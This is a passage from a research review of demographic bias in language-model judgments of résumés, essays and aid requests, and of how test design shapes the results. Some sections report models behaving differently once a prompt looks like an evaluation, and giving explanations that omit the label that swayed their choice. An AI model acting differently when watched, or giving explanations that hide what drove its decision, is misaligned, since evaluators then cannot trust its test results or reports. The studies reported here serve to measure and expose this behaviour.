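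*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) pooled the results of 11 models and found that changing demographic cues altered 2.2% of decisions on average, which is within the paper's 5% allowance for noise. Cues about a person's authority, such as an analyst's credentials, altered 5.8%.

### Names, descriptions and salaries

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate a salary, recommend ten jobs and write a short recommendation for each applicant. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups, with identical qualifications. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, a large DeepSeek model, and small Llama and Mistral models, all from 2023 and 2024 model families. Each model evaluated the applicants both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training.

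Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average female estimate, or from $756 to $2,715. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini had gaps of about 1.0% to 1.4%, and the other three about 2.0% to 2.8%. The gap varied much more between individual résumés. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the average gap was $899, but its *dz* of 0.30 implies that the gaps for individual résumés had a standard deviation of about $3,000, so some résumés got a higher estimate in the female version.

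The male résumés also had words such as "decisive" and the female ones had words such as "empathetic", which could affect a salary estimate whatever the applicant's gender. To separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the names, titles and pronouns, Keita and colleagues combined each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptions in 300 résumés. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average estimate for the female versions.

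| Judge model | Whole male version | Male name, title and pronouns only | Male-coded descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.62% | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% |
| DeepSeek | +2.50% | +1.47% | +1.03% |
| Llama | +3.67% | +1.33% | +2.34% |
| Mistral | +3.67% | +1.19% | +2.48% |

Male names, titles and pronouns raised three models' salary estimates. In the senior expert role, only Llama still showed a significant effect (+1.99%). The descriptions raised salary estimates in all eight combinations of model and role. Much of the original gap was therefore a response to the wording the researchers had added.

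This also helps reconcile the salary results with the interview decisions. GPT-4o-mini gave women slightly more interviews in Gao and colleagues' test but estimated higher salaries for Keita and colleagues' male résumés. Once the descriptions were the same, it no longer estimated significantly higher salaries for men. The two tasks still differ, but GPT-4o-mini's results are not clear evidence that a model can favour women for interviews and men for pay based on a name alone.

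The other outcomes were mixed. The first job the models recommended was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men than for women. Male and female versions of a résumé shared few of their top five job titles, but this is weak evidence of bias because, in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, lists for men and women overlapped as much as two lists for the same person did. The recommendations used more adjectives conveying warmth for women and assertiveness for men, mostly because the models repeated words from the résumés.

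Racial differences in salary depended on the model. With the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, five for Mistral and none for Llama. Asian versions ranked highest on average, and white and Native American versions lowest. But when the researchers asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models recognised only 8% of the white versions, usually answering that they couldn't tell. So a lack of clear cues, rather than bias against white applicants, may partly explain the white versions' low ranking.

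### Identity inferred from an essay

An essay can contain signs of who wrote it even after the name is removed. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) tested what GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could infer from 5,592 American school essays. The model guessed the writer's gender for only 4% to 13% of essays, depending on the topic, and was right 86% to 96% of the time when it did. It almost always made a guess about whether the writer was a native English speaker, with an accuracy of 75% to 87%.

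The accuracy figures for language overstate how well GPT-4o could tell native from non-native speakers. On five of the six topics, native speakers wrote 93% to 97% of the essays, so always guessing "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o was. The sixth topic is stronger evidence that it could tell them apart, because native speakers wrote only 75% of the essays and GPT-4o classified 86% correctly.

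The researchers then had GPT-4o score the essays from 1 to 6 in separate sessions and compared its scores with human raters' scores. Among students whose language background it had identified correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. Among the rest, it was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. These figures measure only the size of the errors, so they don't show whether GPT-4o scored non-native speakers too harshly or too generously. Differences between male and female students were small whether or not it had guessed their gender.

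The larger errors do not prove that GPT-4o used its guess when scoring. Essays by recognisable non-native speakers probably contain more unusual grammar, which might make the writers easier to identify and the essays harder to score. A human rater who ignored the grammar might disagree with GPT-4o even if the model had not inferred the writer's background. A better test would correct the grammar without changing the argument, then compare the change in the model's scores with the change in human scores. We also don't know how many scores would change if GPT-4o could not infer the writer's background, because the study did not compare two versions of the same essay.

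### Clues that remain on an anonymous résumé

Résumés make such a comparison easier, because researchers can add or remove a hobby without rewriting the rest. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names for real jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, one Chinese man's résumé listed Mandarin and a robotics club, and one Malay woman's listed Malay and traditional dance. They tested the resulting 4,000 versions on 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

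The models identified ethnicity and gender with F1 scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. They could identify ethnicity from languages alone. When the researchers removed the languages as well as the other clues, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for ethnicity fell from about 0.97 to 0.13. To identify gender, the models relied on a combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies.

The researchers then had the models choose between each of these résumés and an otherwise identical one without the extra details. In the average model, the best-treated group was chosen 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated group. Chinese men did best and Indian applicants did worst. The ranking was fairly similar across models, but the size of the gap varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B were among the models that came closest to treating the groups equally.

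In a second test, each model scored the résumés separately from 1 to 100. All the versions of a résumé should have tied for the top score because the qualifications were the same. On average, a group had a top-scoring résumé for only about 30% of jobs. The best and worst groups differed by only 6.3 percentage points, so most of the failures to tie affected every group. Chinese men again ranked highest on average, and Malay women ranked lowest. A one-point difference is enough to break a tie, so the low rate doesn't mean that the scores changed greatly, but even one point could decide who makes a shortlist.

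Some details may have mattered for reasons unrelated to ethnicity or gender. For example, a robotics club can be relevant experience for an engineer. The researchers partly addressed this by changing only the applicant's languages, which none of the job advertisements required. The Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested. This suggests that the models were responding to the applicant's apparent ethnicity, although they might also have treated Mandarin as more useful than Malay or Tamil for business in Singapore.

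### Whether explanations mention the cue

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher or employer could detect these effects by reading the model's reasons. It covered six models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B from 2025. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. Each model chose one text from a pair and gave a short reason. The researchers attached a label to each text, such as "written by a human expert", then swapped the labels and checked whether the choice changed and whether the reason mentioned the label.

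Some labels had large effects on which story a model chose, but its explanations rarely or never mentioned them. Claude 3 Haiku chose a story 71 percentage points more often when the label dated it to 2025 instead of 1950, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Qwen3 235B chose stories by "educated" authors 74 points more often than stories by "uneducated" ones, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education.

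Race and gender had much smaller effects. Swapping male and female labels shifted the models' choices by at most 6 points in favour of women and 4 points in favour of men, and none of the explanations mentioned gender. The effects of race were inconsistent, and the largest for stories was the Llama model's 8-point preference for the Black label. These are net shifts, so they don't show how many individual choices changed.

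A mention of race in a model's explanation doesn't show that race affected its choice. On factual questions, Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's race in 46% of its explanations, but its choices shifted by a net of only 3 points towards white authors. Gemma 3 27B mentioned race in 25% of its explanations and showed no net shift. However, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found some significant race and gender effects in hiring decisions that did appear in the models' written reasoning. Explanations can therefore reveal some biases, but an explanation that doesn't mention race or gender is not evidence that the decision was unbiased.

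A model's explanation for a grade can contradict itself. In an example from Zhou and Di Eugenio, a model marked a correct algebra solution right when the student was named Emily and wrong when she was named Ebony. The model didn't mention Ebony's name when explaining her grade. It labeled her answer of 14 incorrect, then gave 14 as the correct answer.

Asking a model for reasons does not reliably make its verdict fairer. When Tan, Khoo and colleagues required a brief explanation before each decision, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring test. In direct comparisons, the gap shrank for nine models and grew for nine.

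## How the design of a bias test changes its result

Studies of similar models have reached opposite conclusions about bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compares eight earlier tests. Models favoured women and ethnic minorities in two, penalised them in four, and showed mixed results in the other two. Conclusions differed even about a single model, GPT-3.5. Because the tests varied in task, materials and demographic cues at once, comparing them can't show which difference affected the results.

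### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent or education and gave them to 14 models, ranging from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Each request had five versions that differed in the cause of hardship. In one scenario, a person without a working car has lost shifts and fallen behind on rent. The first version gives no cause. In the others, the person had an accident, ignored engine trouble, crashed while driving drunk, or crashed while driving drunk and has since started counselling. Only the name signals race and gender, and Lukk chose names that people had rated as about equally competent and hard-working.

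The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, or divided $10,000 among them. The table shows the racial differences in ratings and rankings. A positive number means the models favoured the group named first.

| Comparison | Rating, in points | Ranking, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | +0.09 | No clear difference |
| Hispanic and white | +0.06 | −0.04 (not significant) |
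| Asian and white | +0.05 | −0.07 |

Lukk concludes that the format of a test can reverse the direction of bias. Only the results for Asian claimants support a full reversal, and the differences for them are tiny in both formats. The ratings showed no clear gender effect, and every racial difference in the rankings was smaller than a tenth of a place.

The cause of hardship mattered far more. When models divided the money, people with an external cause received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own problem. Those people received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drunk driving. Counselling or a similar step added $795 on average across all 14 models, but Grok 4.20 added $3,508 and the other 13 averaged about $590. Lukk never mixed medical, rent and education requests in one comparison, so these amounts don't show which of these needs the models prioritised.

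Ratings and rankings may differ because a model can give every request a high rating when it rates them one at a time, but it can't move one person up a ranking without moving someone else down. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) also reports stronger preferences by gender, race and religion when models compare people directly.

Another possible reason is that Lukk's ranking task did not allow ties. If four requests differ only in the name, the model still has to put someone last. Some models gave tied ranks anyway, in 6.8% of these comparisons by race. *Beyond the Name* (2026) shows that a forced choice can mislead. When nine models compared résumés with ties allowed, seven of them declared a tie at least 94% of the time. When they had to choose, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first. The forced choices also produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparator,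 which would look like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

Forced choices between identical requests can't fully explain Lukk's result, however. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, recalculated the ranking penalty for Asian claimants from Lukk's data and found that it was 0.050 places when the requests were identical and 0.075 when they differed.

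The money task shows the same contrast more strongly. In what Lukk calls transparent comparisons, the requests were identical except for the name, and the typical model split the money equally every time. In disguised comparisons, the requests described different situations, and the names rotated among them so that no group had the more sympathetic stories. Equal splits fell to 2% in the disguised comparisons for race. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102.

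Some of that rise may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out across models. Suppose the difference between two claimants' shares varies with a standard deviation of $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race. Over 120 comparisons, the number Lukk used for each model, an unbiased model would still show an absolute gap of about $73 on average. Transparent comparisons have almost no such variation, since most models give everyone $2,500.

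In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe making a similar mistake in an early draft. They compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Even if a model treats all six groups identically, the spread will be about 2.25 times as large as the difference, because six random numbers spread further apart than two.

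### A larger test with disguised comparisons

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. For each domain, they took 12 invented applications from *AgentFairBench* and gave each one the 40 names Lukk used. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. The ranking tests used four kinds of comparison.

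| Comparison | Applications | Names | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Identical | One from each racial group | 100% |
| Irrelevant detail | Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | All from one group | 100% |
| Disguised | Different in quality | One from each racial group | 0% |
| Placebo | Different in quality | All from one group | 0% |

Each disguised comparison looks like ordinary screening on its own. Across the set, each racial group appears equally often with each level of quality and in each position, so a remaining difference between groups suggests that the names affected the results. In the placebo comparisons, the researchers assigned the applicants to made-up groups, so any difference between those groups is due to chance.

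The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. None of the differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, about two of the 36 would reach significance by chance.

The results still hint at a small rating advantage for Black applicants. Their ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the advantage in Lukk's study. The interval for lending implies a *p*-value of about .0025, which misses the .0014 cutoff for a single strong result among 36, but both differences are in the direction Lukk found. The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers reran the hiring ratings on two models with reasoning switched on.

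The main test, chosen before the data came in, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which does not rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's.

### Whether the test could have found a bias

A test can find no bias because there is none or because the test is too imprecise to detect it. To check whether their test was precise enough, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and ran their analysis on the altered data.

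| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably found the two larger disparities planted in the rankings, but the disputed effects are closer in size to the two smaller ones. Planting disparities also tests only the statistical analysis, so it can't show whether the models detected the demographic cues in the names.

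Vohra and Ravikiran's equivalence tests are more informative. An equivalence test shows that an effect is smaller than a set margin if the whole 90% interval lies inside that margin. They used margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings, both taken from Lukk's results. In hiring, the interval for Black applicants' ratings reached 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The interval for their rankings reached 0.174 places, far outside the rankings margin, so the researchers collected four times as many additional comparisons. With all the data, the estimated difference was 0.008 places and the interval reached 0.052, inside the margin.

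But the ranking margin came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. The extended test compared Black and white applicants, for whom Lukk had found no ranking difference, so it doesn't rule out the penalty that Lukk reported. For Asian applicants in hiring, the change between ratings and rankings was close to zero, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations.

The researchers also gave Lukk's original requests to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower than white claimants, and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher. Both effects had the same direction as before, but both intervals included zero. This is weak evidence that something in the aid requests, rather than in the models, produces the pattern.

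### The effects of order and of unequal applications

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that a test's construction affects verdicts more than demographic bias does. Their main evidence is that the first applicant in a list gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. However, the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so their data can't establish which is larger. An order effect is easier to deal with than a demographic one, because researchers can rotate the applicants' positions.

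Their own mistake is a better example of how a test's design can create a bias. When they reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test, Black applicants seemed to do worse by 0.32 standard deviations. With one new wording, Black applicants' ratings averaged 3.01 and white applicants' averaged 3.43.

The gap in the smaller test came from how names were matched with applications. In the full test, every application appeared with every name. In the smaller test, each application appeared with only some of the names, and the weaker applications went more often to Black applicants. Under the original instructions, the applications assigned to Black applicants already had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those assigned to the comparison group. The gap was 0.43 points before the rewording and 0.42 after it.

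When the researchers compared the same applications, the rewording changed the racial difference by −0.01 standard deviations. They repeated the test with equal numbers of each group for every application and again found almost no effect. If a teacher gave a model the bus essay under the name Lakisha and a better essay under the name Emily, the teacher could not tell from Lakisha's lower mark whether race had affected the grading.

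### What the null result does not exclude

The ranking tests could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 places for lending and 0.232 places for triage, so smaller penalties may exist there. The researchers always allowed ties, so forced rankings remain untested. They also used names as the only demographic cue, and a model might react differently to an accent, a dialect or an explicit statement. An average difference can be near zero because verdicts change in both directions and cancel out, as they did in GPT-5.4-mini's interview decisions.

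Small effects can appear even when the test materials stay the same. Morla and colleagues gave the *AgentFairBench* applications to four other models and found that white men's names scored lowest in hiring wherever the difference was statistically reliable. The effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation between repeated runs, too small for an employer to notice in one decision.

### Company details and selective hiring

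*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports much larger gaps. The researchers gave models real IT résumés, changed the applicants' names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview them. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With a simple prompt, however, the gap between Black and white applicants was below 2 percentage points for four open models from 2024 and 2025.

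The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black applicants. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women.

The gap disappeared when GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were asked for a short explanation before the decision. It returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Across the main tests, the largest gap was 12 points.

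Meta's page included remarks about the value of varied backgrounds, which might have led the models to favour Black applicants. Karvonen and Marks deleted these remarks, but gaps of similar size remained. Details about Palantir and General Motors also produced gaps in the same direction.

Part of the increase may come from stricter decisions rather than a stronger preference. With the simple prompt, Gemma 2 27B accepted 95.2% of applicants. At that rate, the racial gap can't exceed 9.6 points, even if every rejected applicant is white, and few applicants are close enough to the cut-off for a slight preference to change the decision. The realistic prompt lowered Gemma's acceptance rate to 79.6% and Mistral's from 86.9% to 39.7%. If the researchers had also asked for scores, they could have checked whether the preference grew.

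### Editing the model's activations

Because instructions against bias had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race and gender from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside it. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and, separately, for texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, gives a direction associated with race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

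For each direction, the edit is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**,

where **v** is the original activation, **u** is the direction with a length of one, and **v** · **u** measures how far the activation lies along it. The value *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people average 3 along the direction and texts about Black people average 1, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.7 moves to 2, and so does one at 1.2. The rest of the activation stays the same. The program makes this change in every layer of the model and for every piece of text it reads.

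The edit reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them. Models had also responded to a less direct cue, favouring applicants who belonged to an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though the researchers had found the race direction using invented scenarios with no such affiliations.

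| Model | Accepted before editing | Accepted after editing | Change in general knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 |

The acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts, and the last column gives the percentage-point change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't be true of Gemma 3 12B. If Black applicants had a 12-point advantage, raising white applicants to the same rate would increase overall acceptance by only 6 points, and the actual increase was 13.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient. An employer using the edit would need to readjust the cut-off and have access to the model's activations,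 which commercial services such as ChatGPT don't provide.

### When a model recognises a fairness test

Models might behave well in simple tests because the purpose is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When given a list of possible answers, the models identified all the transparent comparisons and 70% of the disguised ones as fairness tests. But they also chose that answer for 74% of the placebo comparisons, which didn't compare groups, apparently because it was on the list. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the transparent comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones and 5% of the placebos.

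The models gave the same description for 89% of comparisons where only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. So they seem to identify a test by its nearly identical applications, whether or not race is involved.

Lukk found that models split money equally in transparent comparisons, and suggests that they may have detected a test or that the prompts may have resembled bias tests in their training. The models may also have split the money equally because that is the right answer. Lukk argues that the behaviour is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when only the cause of hardship differed. However, a cause of hardship, unlike a name, can be a reason to give someone more money. A hobby is a better comparison, and the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested chose a tie every time when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Those models had explicit permission to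 tie, but their choice can be explained without reference to race.

Recognising a test can still change what a model does, so its behaviour in the test can differ from its behaviour elsewhere. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and many models shifted their estimates towards that side. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias almost to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly reversed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment didn't involve race or gender.

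This can happen even if the model doesn't conclude that it is in a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) studied which pronouns six open models from 2023 and 2024 linked with physical traits such as long hair. Prompts that mentioned gender or looked like test questions made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Gao and Kreiss argue that a prompt's resemblance to tests in the training data could be enough to cause the shift. Their evidence is less clear because some prompts asked for "the gendered pronoun" that came to mind and others for "the word", which are different questions.

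A model's statement that a prompt looks like a fairness test doesn't prove that recognising the test affected its verdict. To test that, researchers would need to change how recognisable the test is while keeping the applications the same, as Betley and colleagues did by adding a sentence.

### Models, cues, formats or context

Newer models may be less biased, which would help explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found so little. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports that demographic cues did not significantly affect the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs. Changing the cues altered the models' shortlists no more than rerunning the test with the same cues did. But the age of the models can't explain Karvonen and Marks's results, since the same models went from almost no gap to a large one when the prompt changed.

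Some studies also appear to disagree when their results are compatible. Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black applicants by 1.04 percentage points in Gao and colleagues' interview test, and it was one of the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested. A gap of that size in only one of the five models would change their combined result by about 0.2 points, which is within the uncertainty of their estimate.

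The cues differed too. Karvonen and Marks added pronouns to the names, which makes gender clearer but does little to signal race. But they used the same cues in their simple prompts, where the gaps were small, so the cues alone don't explain the increase.

The format of a bias test can change its result. A short explanation removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings but not in another. A yes-or-no question isn't enough to create a gap, because Vohra and Ravikiran asked one in hiring and found a difference of only 0.2 points. Their models accepted 56% of applicants, so a much larger difference was possible.

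Context best explains the largest gaps, because Karvonen and Marks changed it while keeping the models and résumés the same. It is less clear which part of the context is responsible. Gao and colleagues' job advertisements also named real companies, but no model's racial gap was much above 3 points. Their prompts had no description of the company's culture and no instruction to accept only the best candidates.

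Nobody has yet reported running Karvonen and Marks's full prompts on Vohra and Ravikiran's five models. If that test showed large gaps, the earlier null result would be mostly due to short, simple prompts. Otherwise, the two studies' results would more likely differ because they tested different models.

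## How much weight models give to qualifications and to identity

The size of a demographic effect is easier to judge when compared with the effect of something that should matter, such as a degree or years of experience. A small racial gap matters more if qualifications also have little effect on the model's evaluation. Several studies have measured both effects in the same models.

### Résumés built to be better, worse or equal

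With real applicants, nobody knows for certain who is better, and past hiring decisions may be biased. Castleman and colleagues therefore built résumés whose correct order they knew in advance. They collected 186 job advertisements, mostly related to technology, and sorted the qualifications in each into required and preferred. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications, a better version with one to three preferred qualifications added, and a worse version with one to three required qualifications removed. The models also reworded the basic résumé to make pairs with equal qualifications, and the researchers added names or awards suggesting different demographic groups.

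A candidate counts as better than another only if they have all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Two candidates count as equal if they have the same relevant qualifications. Under this rule, nobody has to decide whether a degree is worth more than two years of experience.

If *P*(*a*, *b*) is the model's answer when it compares candidates *a* and *b*, then

criterion validity = share of unequal pairs in which *P*(better, worse) = better

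discriminant validity = share of equal pairs in which *P*(*a*, *b*) = abstain.

A model that picked a candidate at random and never abstained would score 0.5 on criterion validity and 0 on discriminant validity.

The design requires one résumé in each pair to be clearly better than the other, but this is sometimes uncertain. In one pair, the version of a product manager's résumé treated as better gains a computer science degree and experience with AI tools, but loses a line about managing supplier agreements and budgets. In another, seven of eight models abstained when one candidate had a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Castleman and colleagues count those abstentions as errors, but the advertisement also accepted "equivalent practical experience", which the second candidate may have had. They checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors,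 so clear mistakes were probably uncommon.

### Finding the better candidate and recognising a tie

The table shows the results for software engineering jobs. The last column is the abstention rate on equal pairs minus the rate on unequal pairs, so a model that abstained equally often on both would get 0.

| Judge model | Criterion validity | Abstained on unequal pairs | Discriminant validity | Difference in abstention |
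|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
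| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Gemma 3 12B chose the better candidate in 96% of unequal pairs, but it also picked a winner in 63% of equal pairs. Llama 3.3 70B chose the better candidate in only 72% of unequal pairs but called a tie in 96% of equal pairs.

Part of the contrast comes from how readily each model abstains. Llama 3.3 70B picked the worse candidate in about 2% of unequal pairs, and nearly all its other failures were abstentions. Making a model abstain more readily raises its discriminant validity and lowers its criterion validity, just as moving a pass mark changes both invariance and construct sensitivity.

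Prompt wording can have this effect. When a person reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity fell from 0.96 to 0.69 and its discriminant validity rose from 0.37 to 0.89. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.66 and 0.92 with the reworded instructions, so the two models' scores were now similar. The two abilities are separate, but scores on each depend on both the prompt and the model.

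The models had more trouble detecting small differences in qualifications. Across all the technology jobs, when candidates differed by one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B picked the better candidate in 44% of the pairs written by Claude and 50% of those written by Gemini. When they differed by three, it did so in 76% and 88%. Claude Sonnet 4's rates rose from 87% and 93% to 99% on both sets. The models also did worse on software résumés adapted from real ones on Reddit, where average criterion validity was 0.09 lower.

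For most models, over 80% of the errors on unequal pairs were abstentions. Castleman and colleagues consider abstaining less harmful than picking the worse candidate, because a person can then review the case. This is only true if the employer has someone to review it and doesn't treat an abstention as a rejection.

One result suggests that identity can interfere with judgments of merit. When names suggested that the candidates came from different groups, the models failed to pick the better one in 39% to 46% of pairs, depending on the weaker candidate's group. The average failure rate in the main results was about 16%. Castleman and colleagues emphasise that the rates were similar across groups but don't discuss why they were higher than in the main results. Either the names made the models much worse at picking the better candidate, or the two figures come from different selections of pairs.

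### Why a choice between equals can be arbitrary

A model that always picks the first résumé has a discriminant validity of zero but no demographic preference. Another model might abstain on 90 of 100 equally qualified pairs and pick the woman in the other ten. Its discriminant validity would be high, at 0.9, but all of its choices would favour women.

Both patterns appear in milder form in the results for software jobs. Each equal pair here had one man and one woman, and the models could abstain.

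| Judge model | Chose the man | Chose the woman | Abstained | Women's share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 43% | 18% | about 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 42% | 31% | about 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 25% | 60% | about 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 19% | 72% | about 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4% | 10% | 86% | about 71% |

Llama 3.1 8B made the most unnecessary choices, but it split them almost evenly. DeepSeek-V3.1 made far fewer, and most favoured women, although its percentage is less certain because it is based on few choices.

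Some models described the candidates as equally qualified, then picked one for "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. Rewording the résumés may have contributed to these arbitrary choices. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) changed only how résumés presented the same evidence of competence. Of the six model set-ups tested, Llama 3.1 8B was the best at finding stronger candidates, with a validity of 0.781, but it still reversed 29.6% of its decisions. Mistral 7B v0.3, from 2024, had a validity of 0.644 and reversed 41.4%.

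Many employers need a ranking and don't allow a model to abstain. Castleman and colleagues therefore also forced the models to choose between equals and measured

selection rate of a group = pairs in which the model chose that group's candidate ÷ all pairs that included one.

An unbiased model should have a selection rate of about 0.5 for every group. White men had the lowest rates overall. The models chose women more often than men and Black candidates more often than white ones. GPT-5's rates were nearly equal, but Claude Sonnet 4's were not, even though it was the best at finding the better candidate. The researchers suggest overcorrection as a possible cause. Gao and colleagues also found small advantages for Black and female applicants in most models released since 2024.

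The gaps were smaller or reversed for a sales job that required German. This may be because several of the white names in the study's examples include German surnames, such as Koch and Schmitt. A model might treat these surnames as extra evidence that the applicant speaks German, even though both résumés met the requirement.

Awards and memberships that signalled a candidate's group produced larger gaps than names did. When the models could abstain and only the names differed, they wrongly preferred each group's candidate in 10% to 12% of equally qualified pairs. With awards and memberships, the rate was 14% for white men and 22% to 25% for the other groups. Names are a cleaner test, though, because the awards differed in more than the recipient's group. A Black man's award might come from the "National Association of Black Professionals" and a white man's from the "European Men's Professional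 Association", and a model might give the second award less credit because the organisation sounds unfamiliar or odd.

For nurse practitioner jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black candidate in 37% of equal pairs and the white candidate in 14%, while GPT-4o-mini chose the Black candidate in 42% and the white candidate in 21%. The paper reports the opposite pattern for software jobs, but its race figures for those jobs are identical to its gender figures, probably because of a copying mistake.

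### Estimating the weight of each attribute

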